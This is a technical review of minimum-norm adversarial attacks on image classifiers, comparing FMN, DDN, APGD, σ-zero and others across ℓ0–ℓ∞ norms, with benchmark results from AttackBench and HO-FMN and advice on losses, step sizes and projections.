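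The other attacks were FAB in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, Carlini–Wagner and DDN in ℓ2, and Brendel–Bethge in all four norms. Each cell below gives FMN's median distance, then the smallest median among the other attacks. All figures come from untargeted attacks after 1,000 queries, where a query is one forward pass.

| Norm | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 7 / 7 | 9 / 8 | 15 / 15 | 5 / 94 | 8 / 8 | 11 / 12 | 14 / 13 |
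| ℓ1 | 5.57 / 6.26 | 2.95 / 3.08 | 12.04 / 13.16 | 1.96 / 5.44 | 3.04 / 3.75 | 3.43 / 4.29 | 8.26 / 8.62 |
| ℓ2 | 1.41 / 1.43 | 1.23 / 1.34 | 2.50 / 2.56 | 0.94 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.134 / 0.138 | 0.339 / 0.330 | 0.226 / 0.227 | 0.404 / 0.402 | 0.032 / 0.032 | 0.040 / 0.041 | 0.024 / 0.024 |

FMN had the smallest median in 17 of the 28 comparisons, tied in six and lost in five. Its advantage was most consistent in ℓ1, where it won on every network by 4% to 64%. In ℓ0 the medians were within one pixel of each other except on M4, where Brendel–Bethge changed 94 pixels and FMN changed five.

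FMN compared worst in ℓ2 on M4, where its median perturbation was 19% larger than DDN's. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered FMN's first steps on the robust networks where it did worse.

The FMN paper is inconsistent about its ℓ∞ results. It claims in the abstract that FMN significantly outperforms existing ℓ∞ attacks in perturbation size, convergence speed and computation time, but in the conclusion it claims only that FMN rivals other attacks in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. FMN's median ℓ∞ distances are all within about 3% of the best rival's, which supports the weaker claim. FMN is clearly faster per query.

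### How fast FMN settles

Pintor and colleagues measured speed by timing each query and by counting the queries an attack needs to come within 10% of the result it reaches after 1,000 queries.

| Network and norm | Attack | Median distance | Queries to come within 10% | Milliseconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, ℓ1 | FMN | 3.04 | 48 | 27.3 |
| C1, ℓ1 | FAB | 4.79 | 124 | 84.0 |
| C1, ℓ1 | Brendel–Bethge | 3.75 | 674 | 32.6 |
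| C1, ℓ2 | FMN | 0.61 | 28 | 24.9 |
| C1, ℓ2 | DDN | 0.64 | 13 | 24.1 |
| C1, ℓ2 | Brendel–Bethge | 0.63 | 22 | 26.6 |
| C1, ℓ2 | FAB | 0.66 | 18 | 84.3 |
| C1, ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 | 67 | 25.9 |
| C1, ℓ∞ | FMN | 0.032 | 22 | 24.8 |
| C1, ℓ∞ | Brendel–Bethge | 0.032 | 20 | 61.3 |
| C1, ℓ∞ | FAB | 0.033 | 50 | 84.6 |
| M4, ℓ2 | FMN | 0.94 | 190 | 9.2 |
| M4, ℓ2 | DDN | 0.79 | 474 | 8.6 |
| M4, ℓ2 | Brendel–Bethge | 1.61 | 337 | 12.4 |
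| M4, ℓ2 | FAB | 2.97 | 532 | 36.7 |

For C1 in ℓ1, multiplying the last two columns shows that FMN took about an eighth as long as FAB and a seventeenth as long as Brendel–Bethge. It also ended with the smallest distance. In ℓ2 on the same network, DDN converged in fewer queries than FMN, but its final median distance was 5% higher.

Each attack's query count is measured against its own final result, so an attack can have a low count because it settled quickly on a poor answer. On M4 in ℓ2, FMN needed 190 queries and DDN needed 474, but DDN's answer was better. On M4 in ℓ1, FAB needed 569 queries and FMN needed 631, but FAB settled near a norm of 109.4 and FMN near 1.96.

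Pintor and colleagues write that FMN rarely needs more than 100 steps. It needed more in four of the 28 untargeted tests and nine of the 28 targeted ones. Most of these cases were on M2 and M4.

### The tuning behind a 1,000-query result

For the medians above, Pintor and colleagues ran every attack 10 to 16 times on each image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the best result. They ran FMN 12 times, combining two values of γ, three of α and two starting points. A "1,000-query" result for FMN thus took about 12,000 forward and 12,000 backward passes per image.

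The same applies to the convergence figures if they come from the same best-of-several curves, as they appear to. FMN's 48 queries on C1 would then mean 12 runs of 48 steps, or 576 forward and 576 backward passes. The other attacks had similar numbers of runs, so the comparison between attacks is still reasonable. But an evaluator who runs FMN once for 48 steps should not expect to reach the distance in the table.

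Pintor and colleagues also reported results for each attack and network using the single setting that worked best across all images. These results are closer to what most evaluators would get.

| Network and norm | Attack | Median, best setting for each image | Median, one setting for all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, ℓ1 | FMN | 3.04 | 4.28 |
| M4, ℓ2 | FMN | 0.94 | 1.56 |
| M4, ℓ2 | DDN | 0.79 | 1.15 |
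| M2, ℓ0 | FMN | 9 | 33 |
| M2, ℓ0 | Brendel–Bethge | 8 | 152 |

FMN's medians rise by 41% and 66% in the first two rows, far more than most of the gaps between attacks. On M2 in ℓ0, Brendel–Bethge is slightly better than FMN when tuned for each image and far worse when not. FMN is therefore less sensitive to its settings than some rivals, but its results still depend on them. In ℓ2, with one setting each, FMN and DDN each have the smaller median on three networks and tie on C3.

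A last experiment compared FMN with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard fixed-radius attack. Pintor and colleagues chose one setting per attack using 20 validation images, then ran both for 1,000 queries on 1,000 other ImageNet images. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded within the radius.

| Norm and radius | ResNet18, PGD | ResNet18, FMN | VGG16, PGD | VGG16, FMN |
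|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, 1.0 | 31.4% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 39.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.15 | 61.7% | 65.8% | 61.4% | 66.2% |
| ℓ∞, 0.0004 | 51.0% | 55.2% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

FMN matched or beat PGD at attacking within a fixed radius, although FMN was not given the radius. However, the comparison used undefended networks and very small radii, with an ℓ∞ radius of about a tenth of one brightness level. PGD also kept a single step size for the whole run, while newer fixed-radius attacks such as APGD adjust theirs.

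### Steps, queries and seconds

A budget of 1,000 queries allows different amounts of computation depending on what the evaluator counts as a query. For FMN and DDN, 1,000 steps use 1,000 queries if only forward passes count and 2,000 if backward passes count too.

Whether backward passes are counted matters more for FAB, because they make up most of its passes. Pintor and colleagues counted only forward passes and gave FAB 500 steps per run. This left out thousands of backward passes, which contributed to FAB's time of 84 milliseconds per query. In a later benchmark with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes combined, one version of FAB used 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes per image, enough for about 180 steps. FMN got 1,000 steps under either way of counting.

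Adding forward and backward passes together is also a simplification, since a backward pass usually takes longer. Running time reflects this difference, but it also depends on the hardware, the code and how many images the attack processes together.

### AttackBench and its common budget

In *AttackBench* (AAAI 2025), Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations under one set of rules. The implementations came from six software libraries and the original authors' code. They ran only untargeted attacks, against five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, including one undefended network for each dataset. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet validation images.

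Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes together. Cinà and colleagues kept each implementation's default settings but shortened most versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack to fit this limit. They turned fixed-radius attacks into minimum-norm attacks by searching over ten radii. The search doubles the radius after a failure or halves it after a success until it has one radius that fails and one that succeeds, then bisects the interval between them.

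The benchmark enforces the limit without editing any attack's code by wrapping the network in code that counts passes. Once an image has used up its 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but cannot improve its answer.

The wrapper also stores the smallest adversarial perturbation found during the run. Some libraries return only the last point they reached, so a user who relies on a library's own output may get a larger distance than the one recorded in the benchmark.

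Default settings make the test easy to reproduce, but they favour attacks whose defaults happen to suit a budget of 2,000 passes. AttackBench measures how well an attack does without tuning, while Pintor and colleagues tested how well it can do after tuning.

### The optimality score

Medians from different networks are hard to average, because one network may have distances ten times as large as another. AttackBench instead compares each attack's robustness curve with the best curve from the whole pool. For every image, the pool's best distance is the smallest that any of the tested implementations found. The score is

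score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

Here ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the radius at which the best curve reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve over the same range. (The AAAI version prints ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ. The formula needs the accuracy on unaltered images, as in the extended version.)

Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the pool's best distances are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Then ρ is 1 and ε₀ is 0.8. An attack finds distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. Because the area stops at 0.8, the last distance counts as 0.8:

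A* = (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.5

A = (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.525

score = (0.8 − 0.525) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.275 / 0.3 ≈ 0.92.

The attack loses points only on the second image. It overestimated the distance on the fourth by 25%, but this didn't affect the score, which would still be 0.92 if the attack had returned 5.0 or found no adversarial example.

Each correctly classified image adds to the score's numerator the amount by which its distance falls below ε₀, or zero if its distance is larger. Since ε₀ is the largest best distance of any image, the image that sets it adds nothing, and images with best distances just below ε₀ add very little. The score therefore depends mostly on the easier images, and an attack that fails on the few most robust ones can still score close to 1.

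The hardest image also affects how much the other errors count. Suppose its best distance were 4 instead of 0.8, and the attack again found nothing nearer. The other three images are unchanged, but the score becomes

(3.8 + 3.5 + 3.4) / (3.8 + 3.6 + 3.4) = 10.7 / 10.8 ≈ 0.99.

Cinà and colleagues partly intend this, because they want a gap of a given size to lower the score less on a network that is harder to attack. But a score of 0.99 on one network and 0.92 on another may then reflect the same errors on most images.

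A score of 1 means the attack matched the pool on every image, though the true minimum may be smaller. An attack that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0.

The overall score is the plain average over the networks for one dataset. A new attack can lower the pool's best distances, which changes the scores of all the other attacks even if no one reruns them. Cinà and colleagues designed the online ranking to change in this way, so it may now differ from the scores below, which come from the extended version of May 2025.

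### Rankings by norm

The table gives the three highest scores for each norm, multiplied by 100, with running times in brackets. APGDt is a form of APGD that targets several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. BIM is an early fixed-radius attack. σ-zero and VFGA are attacks designed for ℓ0.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4 (292 s), FMN 85.3 (279 s), VFGA 80.2 (106 s) | σ-zero 99.8 (345 s), FMN 87.5 (359 s), VFGA 71.2 (76 s) |
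| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2 (280 s), APGD 90.9 (892 s), FMN 90.4 (276 s) | APGD 98.0 (1,086 s), PDPGD 97.3 (339 s), APGDt 94.8 (990 s) |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9 (278 s), APGD 92.9 (709 s), APGDt 92.2 (642 s) | DDN 98.6 (336 s), APGDt 98.1 (325 s), BIM 97.3 (1,252 s) |
| ℓ∞ | APGDt 97.6 (626 s), APGD 97.5 (712 s), BIM 94.6 (692 s) | APGDt 99.2 (359 s), PDPGD 98.2 (409 s), FMN 98.2 (335 s) |

The largest gap between first and second place is in ℓ0, where σ-zero leads FMN by more than 12 points on both datasets and takes about as long. In 2021, before σ-zero existed, FMN beat its only ℓ0 rival by a wide margin on some networks. VFGA is much faster than σ-zero or FMN because it stops early, but on ImageNet it found an adversarial example for only 63.6% of the images.

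In ℓ2, DDN and bisected APGD share first place on CIFAR-10 with equal average scores, but they do better on different networks. DDN scored 88.7 to APGD's 81.1 on a network trained for provable robustness, and 83.2 to APGD's 92.8 on one with a defence that obscures its gradients. FMN came fifth on CIFAR-10 with 90.8 and fourth on ImageNet with 97.1.

In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, FMN does not rank in the top five. Its scores on the five networks average about 90, ranging from 80 on the network trained for provable robustness to nearly 99 on one trained with extra generated images. PGD, which FMN matched or beat on ImageNet in 2021, scored higher, with 93.2. These results fit the 2021 paper's more cautious conclusion better than its abstract.

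Cinà and colleagues did no significance tests, so small differences in the table, such as APGDt's 97.6 against APGD's 97.5, are not a good reason to prefer one attack over another. Some of them also helped develop σ-zero, DDN or FMN, which is a possible conflict of interest in the benchmark, but their code is public and attacks by other groups lead in ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later account by the same group, again lists σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the attacks that consistently did best. It summarises the same experiments, so it does not independently confirm the ranking.

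### How much an adaptive radius saves at equal budgets

The running times in the table suggest that bisection takes two or three times as long as attacking with an adaptive radius. Much of this difference comes from the software, because bisection needs a separate radius for each image in a batch, and of the libraries tested, only AdvLib lets a fixed-radius attack use a different radius for each image.

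On the undefended CIFAR-10 network in ℓ∞, the original APGDt code scored 99.5 in 626 seconds, and AdvLib's version scored 99.4 in 169 seconds. FMN scored 97.0 and took at least 263 seconds, depending on the library. With a batch of one image, the time gap between APGD and PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack, nearly disappeared, with APGD taking 10.0 seconds and PDPGD 12.4.

Another reason to treat the ranking's running times with caution is that, for CIFAR-10, they match the entries for single networks, while the scores beside them are averages over five. The ℓ∞ times come from the undefended network, and the times for the other norms come from the network trained with generated images.

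At 2,000 passes, then, an adaptive radius has no general advantage over bisection with a good fixed-radius attack. It should have an advantage at smaller budgets. With 200 passes, DDN can take 100 steps in a single run, whereas a search over ten radii can take only ten steps at each. In the 2018 tests, DDN's median after 100 steps was within about 1% of its median after 1,000. AttackBench used a single budget, so it did not test this prediction.

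The Carlini–Wagner attack also did better at 2,000 passes than the 2018 comparison might suggest. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network in ℓ2, a short search for the penalty weight was nearly enough, and AdvLib's version of the attack scored 96.0 to DDN's 98.0. The short search was not enough on the network trained for provable robustness, where the attack scored 58.2 and DDN 88.7.

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise or project the gradient, and none keeps a fixed step size. DDN and FMN have both features, but so do several attacks without an adaptive radius. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either feature, because the attacks differ in many other ways.

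### One attack in different libraries

The choice of library can change a result more than the choice of attack. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9, while the version in ART, a widely used library, scored about 26. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to ART's default of starting the attack from five random points at each radius, where the original uses one.

Ten radii share 2,000 passes, so each should use about 200. Five starts at one radius can use 1,000, so the budget may run out before the search reaches the smaller radii. On the network trained with generated images, ART's version found adversarial examples for 94% of the images but scored only 3, because nearly all of the examples were too far from their source images. The original version scored 97. Five starts might well help with a larger budget, so the low score applies only to this default under this limit.

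Reimplementations of an attack sometimes outperform the original code. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored 36.2 in ℓ2 and 39.1 in ℓ∞, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9 and 97.0. The two use different losses by default, which may be the cause.

FMN's scores also vary between implementations. Foolbox's ℓ2 version scored about 54 on average over the five CIFAR-10 networks, while the leading version scored 90.8. In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, Foolbox's FMN matched the original almost exactly, so whatever lowers the score affects only its ℓ2 version. In ℓ0, Foolbox's FMN crashed during the projection.

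AdvLib's two versions of DDN scored 82.4 and 98.0 on the CIFAR-10 network with the smallest distances. Judging by its name, the better version, DDN-NQ, skips the rounding to 256 brightness levels. Rounding can make a noticeable difference when the nearest misclassified image is only a few hundredths away in ℓ2. An evaluator who needs valid 8-bit images has to accept the larger distance.

Foolbox's version of Brendel–Bethge shows how a low score can misrepresent an algorithm. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, it succeeded on 5.4% of the images in ℓ2, barely more than the 5.2% that the network already misclassifies. It used 634 forward passes per image and no backward passes, so it never began to follow the decision boundary. Pintor and colleagues also used Foolbox's code, but they supplied a misclassified starting image for every input, and the attack was competitive in their tests.

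Other faults stop a run. The original Brendel–Bethge code crashes if any image in the batch is still correctly classified after initialisation, and DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library crashes when an image's label equals the number of classes. The evaluator can at least see a crash, whereas ART's APGD ran to completion and returned valid adversarial examples, and only a comparison with other attacks revealed how far they were from the best known distances. On the benchmark's project page, Cinà, Rony and Pintor suggest that incorrect evaluations may have inflated published results.

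## Choosing the loss, step sizes and variant for each norm

A correct implementation can still give a loose estimate if its settings don't suit the model or the norm. An evaluator who runs FMN or a similar attack has to choose a loss, a way of scaling the gradient and a schedule of step sizes. For some norms, a specialised attack does better than FMN.

### The loss

Most attacks use cross-entropy, the margin loss L, or the difference-of-logits ratio. The ratio loss divides L by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, as ALMA does. (With the second-highest score in the denominator, the ratio would be exactly 1 for every correctly classified image and would have no gradient.)

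Suppose a model with three classes gives an image of a 3 the scores 4.1 for "3", 3.2 for "8" and 2.7 for "5". Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves the label and the decision boundary unchanged, but it changes two of the losses:

| Loss | Original scores | Scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.503 | 0.000124 |
| Margin loss | 0.9 | 9 |
| Ratio loss | 0.643 | 0.643 |

Multiplying the margin loss by ten is harmless in FMN. The gradient also grows tenfold, but FMN normalises it, so every step stays the same.

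Rescaling the scores changes the direction of the cross-entropy gradient as well as its size. The gradient pushes the true class down and all the wrong classes up, in proportion to their predicted probabilities. With the original scores, "8" gets 62% of the upward push and "5" gets 38%. After the rescaling, "8" gets over 99%, and the direction is almost the same as for the margin loss.

Normalising the gradient corrects its size but cannot restore terms that have rounded to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the term that lowers the true class rounds to zero once L exceeds about 17, while the terms that raise the wrong classes last until L is around 90 to 100. Between those values, the attack works only by raising the wrong classes.

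The ratio loss has a different weakness on confident predictions. While the model is correct and the ratio equals r, a step against the loss's gradient raises the second-highest score with weight 1, and lowers the highest with weight 1 − r and the third-highest with weight r. If the true class scores 20 and the others stay at 3.2 and 2.7, r is 0.97, so the step mostly separates the two wrong classes and barely lowers the true class's score. Near the boundary, r approaches 0 and the direction becomes that of the margin loss.

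In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2025) rebuilt FMN so that an evaluator can swap its loss, optimiser and step-size schedule. For comparison, they also ran APGD with cross-entropy and with the ratio loss on 12 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The ratio loss gave the lower robust accuracy on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, by up to 3.5 percentage points. Cross-entropy gave the lower robust accuracy on the other two and on all three ImageNet models, by up to 1.5 points.

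The gap can be much larger with a different optimiser. Liang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model with their general-purpose solver at an ℓ1 radius of 12 and measured 28.6% robust accuracy with cross-entropy but 0% with the margin loss. They suspect that the poor numerical scaling of cross-entropy is the cause. On an ImageNet subset in ℓ2, however, cross-entropy did slightly better, reducing robust accuracy to 42.8%, compared with 44.5% for the margin loss.

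The margin or ratio loss is therefore a sensible first choice, and cross-entropy is worth a second run.

### Scaling the gradient

The original FMN divides the gradient by its ℓ2 length. Mura and colleagues instead use the vector of size 1, in the norm under attack, that best aligns with the gradient. σ-zero, an ℓ0 attack, divides by the largest absolute entry. For the gradient (0.5, −0.3, 0.1), these rules give:

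| Rule | Scaled gradient |
|---|---|
| Divide by ℓ2 length | (0.845, −0.507, 0.169) |
| Best-aligned vector, ℓ∞ | (1, −1, 1) |
| Best-aligned vector, ℓ1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Divide by largest entry | (1, −0.6, 0.2) |

The ℓ∞ rule keeps only the signs, so every pixel moves by the full step size. This matches the linear case, where the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation changes every pixel by the same amount.

The effect of a step size depends on how the attack scales the gradient. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, a step of ℓ2 length 1 changes each value by 0.018 if the gradient has the same magnitude for every value, whereas a sign step of size 1 would push every value to the end of its range. Using the same step size in a different implementation can therefore alter the change to each value by a factor of more than fifty.

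### Optimiser and schedule

Plain gradient descent follows the current gradient. Momentum adds a running average of earlier steps, which damps back-and-forth movement. Adam, an optimiser widely used for training networks, also divides each entry by a running average of its size. AdaMax divides by a running maximum instead.

This division has little effect with sign steps, because nearly every entry already has size 1, so Adam behaves much like gradient descent with momentum. Adam may suit the other norms better, where the entries differ in size.

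The steps must start large enough for δ to reach the current radius and change direction, and end small enough to measure the distance precisely. Under a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the last tenth of the steps average 0.8% of the initial size. For an ℓ∞ attack that starts with steps of 0.05, that average is 0.0004, or about a tenth of one brightness level.

A plateau schedule cuts the step size when the loss stops improving. The standard PyTorch version uses one step size for the whole batch and adjusts it based on the average loss, so one difficult image can affect the steps for all the others. Mura and colleagues rewrote it to adjust each image's step size based on that image's own loss.

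### HO-FMN

HO-FMN searches for these settings automatically for each model. It covers 12 configurations, combining three losses with four pairings of optimiser and schedule. Mura and colleagues tested it only for the ℓ∞ norm.

| Component | Settings searched |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Initial step 8/255 to 10, momentum 0 to 0.9, weight decay 0.01 to 1, dampening 0 to 0.2 |
| Adam or AdaMax, constant step size | Initial step 8/255 to 10, weight decay 0.01 to 1, two averaging rates from 0 to 0.999 |
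| Cosine schedule, with gradient descent | None; the step size falls to 0 |
| Plateau schedule, with gradient descent | Reduction factor 0.1 to 0.5, waiting time of 2, 5 or 10 steps |

Weight decay pulls δ towards zero, and dampening reduces the weight of each new gradient in the momentum average. The search leaves the radius step γ at its usual initial value of 0.05. HO-FMN drops FMN's initial distance estimate, because computing it could require an extra backward pass when the attack uses another loss. In preliminary tests, the estimate made the first steps more efficient but hardly changed the final result.

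For each configuration, HO-FMN runs 32 trials of Bayesian optimisation. Each trial attacks a batch of 128 images for 200 steps and records the median perturbation size. The first eight trials spread their settings evenly over the search space. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts the median for untested settings and the uncertainty of each prediction. The next trial uses the settings with the largest expected improvement, which may have a low predicted median or a very uncertain one.

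In the tuning data, the ratio loss ranked first on all nine CIFAR-10 models. With gradient descent and a cosine schedule, it ranked first on six of them and in the top three on all nine. The margin loss ranked first on two of the three ImageNet models. But when two losses reached the top three on a CIFAR-10 model with the same optimiser and schedule, their medians always differed by less than 1%, so the choice of loss mattered little in those cases after tuning.

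The configuration that ranked first in tuning lowered robust accuracy at the usual radius by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points compared with the original FMN, on 1,000 separate test images per dataset. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the new attack also used sign steps where the original used ℓ2 scaling.

Mura and colleagues attribute the success of the ratio loss to its scale invariance, which they say makes the step size easier to tune. But with sign steps and a cosine schedule, the scale of the margin loss has no effect on the attack, so the ratio loss's advantage in this setting must come from the direction of the gradient or from chance in the search.

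Mura and colleagues report that HO-FMN beat the better of the two APGD versions on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, but that count uses whichever of three HO-FMN configurations did best on the test images. The top-ranked configuration alone won on four of the nine, tied on one and lost on four. It also won on all three ImageNet models.

On the six CIFAR-10 models where gradient descent with the ratio loss and a cosine schedule ranked first, the best initial sign step was between 1.2 and 6.4 times the median distance. As a rough guide, an evaluator who expects a median distance of 0.05 could start with steps of 0.1. Some of the chosen values lay at the edge of the permitted range, including the smallest initial step allowed on two CIFAR-10 models, so a wider search might find better settings.

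### What the tuning costs

Tuning one configuration took 263 seconds on average, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single FMN run on one batch. If all 12 configurations take about as long, tuning for one model takes roughly 53 minutes.

One configuration needs 32 × 128 × 200 = 819,200 forward passes and as many backward passes, so all 12 need about 9.8 million of each. A 200-step attack on 1,000 test images needs 200,000 of each, so the full search takes as much computation as about 49 such attacks. Mura and colleagues did not compare tuning with using the same computation for restarts.

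They compared the running times of the tuned attack and APGD with bisection on one CIFAR-10 model. The tuned attack took about 5 seconds for a batch of 128 images and found a median distance of 0.053. APGD took 18 to 20 seconds for five rounds of bisection and reached 0.054. The difference in distance is smaller than the last bisection interval of 1/255, or about 0.004. The times also exclude tuning, and with it included, the tuned attack would save time only after roughly 2,000 images.

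An evaluator can reduce computation by tuning only gradient descent with the ratio loss and a cosine schedule. This takes one twelfth of the full search and uses a configuration that ranked well on every CIFAR-10 model in the test. The evaluator should still tune on separate images and report the tuning passes alongside those of the attack.

### ℓ0: σ-zero

FMN handles ℓ0 by limiting how many values may change. σ-zero instead sets a minimum size for each change and adjusts that size as it runs. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed values with a smooth approximation:

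count(δ) ≈ Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to the sum, a change of 0.1 adds 0.909 and a change of 0.01 adds 0.091. For δ = (0.5, −0.3, 0.1), the approximate count is 2.89 instead of 3. Unlike the true count, the approximation has a gradient that the attack can use to shrink small changes. The gradient is largest for changes of about 0.018 and very small for large changes, so the attack can keep a few large changes while removing many small ones.

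The attack minimises max(L, 0) plus this sum divided by d, the number of values. It also adds 1 to the loss while the model is correct, but this constant has no gradient. Once the model is wrong, max(L, 0) is flat, so only the sum affects the next step. The attack therefore alternates between looking for an error and reducing the number of changes, without a penalty weight to tune.

1. Start with δ = 0, a threshold τ of 0.3 and a step size of 1.
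2. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
3. Step against the gradient and clip every pixel to its valid range.
4. Set every change smaller than τ to zero.
5. Lower the step size along a cosine curve.
6. Raise τ by 0.01 times the step size if the model errs, and lower it by the same amount if not.
7. Store δ if it causes an error with fewer changes than the best so far.
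8. Repeat lines 2 to 7 until the steps run out.

Line 4 is essential because gradient descent makes changes small but rarely exactly zero. In an ablation test on both CIFAR-10 models, the complete attack changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 values on the first model and 20 on the second. Without line 4, the median was at least 3,004 on both. On the first model, dropping either the gradient scaling or the adjustment of τ raised the median to at most 65, but dropping both raised it to 505.

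The next table gives the median number of changed values for five models, with seconds per image in brackets. Each attack ran for up to 1,000 steps with its default settings. The Brendel–Bethge runs started from misclassified images.

| Model | FMN | Brendel–Bethge | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 29 (0.21) | 19 (0.77) | 16 (0.31) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained with extra data | 26 (0.59) | 16 (4.68) | 11 (0.73) |
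| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ1 | 52 (0.24) | 34 (5.28) | 32 (0.43) |
| ImageNet, undefended | 12 (0.73) | 7 (232) | 5 (1.18) |
| ImageNet, trained for ℓ∞ | 58 (4.28) | 31 (178) | 23 (5.72) |

σ-zero takes up to about twice as long as FMN but finds much sparser perturbations. Brendel–Bethge comes closest in quality, but on ImageNet it takes between 30 and 200 times as long as σ-zero. AttackBench also ranked σ-zero first in ℓ0.

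σ-zero did well against fixed-radius attacks too, although it was slightly behind on one CIFAR-10 model. With 50 changes allowed there, it succeeded on 82.7% of the images, compared with 84.6% for a version of Sparse-PGD. On the ImageNet model trained for ℓ∞, with 100 changes allowed, σ-zero succeeded on 78.8% and its best rival on 66.3%.

Cinà and colleagues used the same settings for all models and report that σ-zero needs no careful tuning, so an evaluator with spare computation can first try more steps or new starting points. PDPGD is another option, and Scionis and colleagues replaced its ℓ0 shrinking rule with one based on ℓ2/3, a smoother stand-in for the ℓ0 count, to get sparser results.

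### ℓ1: sparse steps and the pixel range

A dense step quickly uses up an ℓ1 radius. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness level (1/255) gives an ℓ1 norm of 12.05, just over the usual radius of 12. Changing only 31 values by about 0.39 each gives the same norm.

In the linear case, the best ℓ1 perturbation puts as much of the change as possible on the pixel with the strongest gradient. Changing one pixel per step would be slow, so ℓ1 attacks usually change a small group. SLIDE, a fixed-radius attack, changes only the values with the top 1% of gradient entries, or about 31 values on CIFAR-10. The ℓ1 version of APGD also takes sparse sign steps, and it uses the sparsity of its perturbations to decide when to reduce the step size.

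Large changes to single pixels often push them outside the valid range. Suppose two pixels have the values 0.9 and 0.5, the proposed perturbation is (0.7, 0.3) and the ℓ1 radius is 0.3. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball gives (0.3, 0). The first pixel can rise by only 0.1, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0), which uses a third of the radius.

A joint projection enforces both limits by subtracting a common amount λ from the size of every proposed change and then clipping each result to its pixel's range. The attack searches for the λ at which the clipped sizes add up to the radius, or uses 0 if they already fit. In the example, λ is 0.1, which gives (0.1, 0.2) and uses the whole radius. FMN projects and clips separately, so it can leave part of its radius unused.

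### Do ℓ1 attacks need large changes to a few pixels?

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) capped the change to each colour value while keeping the ℓ1 radius fixed. They ran APGD, SLIDE and FMN for 100 steps on six combinations of dataset and undefended model, which gave 18 settings. The ℓ1 radius was 4 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 20 for ImageNet.

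In every setting, the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate with some cap of 32/255 or less. At the tightest such cap, the attack kept a median of 97% of that rate, and the largest change in a typical perturbation fell by 80%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, APGD succeeded on 89.0% of the images without a cap and 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. At that cap, a perturbation must change at least 1,275 values to use the full radius.

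The cap on per-pixel change has to be applied while the attack runs. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished FMN perturbations to 16/255, the success rate on a CIFAR-10 model was only 3.8%. Including the cap in FMN's projection step raised it to 91.9%, because the attack could compensate for the capped pixels by changing others.

Sometimes a cap even increased the success rate. On an ImageNet vision transformer, APGD succeeded on 78.8% of the images with a cap of 32/255 and on 63.5% without one. Every perturbation that satisfies the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed some successful perturbations.

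More restarts reduced this gap but did not close it. Against a ResNet-50 on 700 ImageNet images, five uncapped runs of APGD reached 92.4%, while a single run with a cap of 64/255 reached 92.7%. The difference is only two images, but the capped attack used a fifth of the computation. A capped run is therefore a useful addition to an ordinary ℓ1 evaluation.

The results varied more for adversarially trained models. On a model trained for ℓ1, APGD kept at least 95% of its success with a cap of 32/255, but on two models trained for ℓ∞ it kept less than that under every tested cap. Evaluators should therefore not replace the uncapped attack with a capped one, especially on a defended model.

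### APGDmin for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞

APGD is among the strongest attacks in ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but it needs a radius in advance. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if recent progress has stalled. Scionis and colleagues built APGDmin by adding an adaptive radius to this procedure.

APGDmin sets and adjusts its radius much as FMN does. At each checkpoint where it halves the step, it returns to the best adversarial example.

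The step size also scales with the radius. If the radius falls from 0.040 to 0.038, a step of 0.020 becomes 0.019. Without this rule, a step that suited a large initial radius could be far too long once the radius shrinks. The ℓ1 version keeps APGD's sparse steps and its joint projection onto the ball and the pixel range.

A single run of APGDmin replaces the repeated runs of bisection, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose an initial step size for each model. Scionis and colleagues gave APGDmin a share of the budget in their ensembles for all three norms. Because the ensembles combine it with other attacks, those results don't show how APGDmin alone compares with DDN or FMN.

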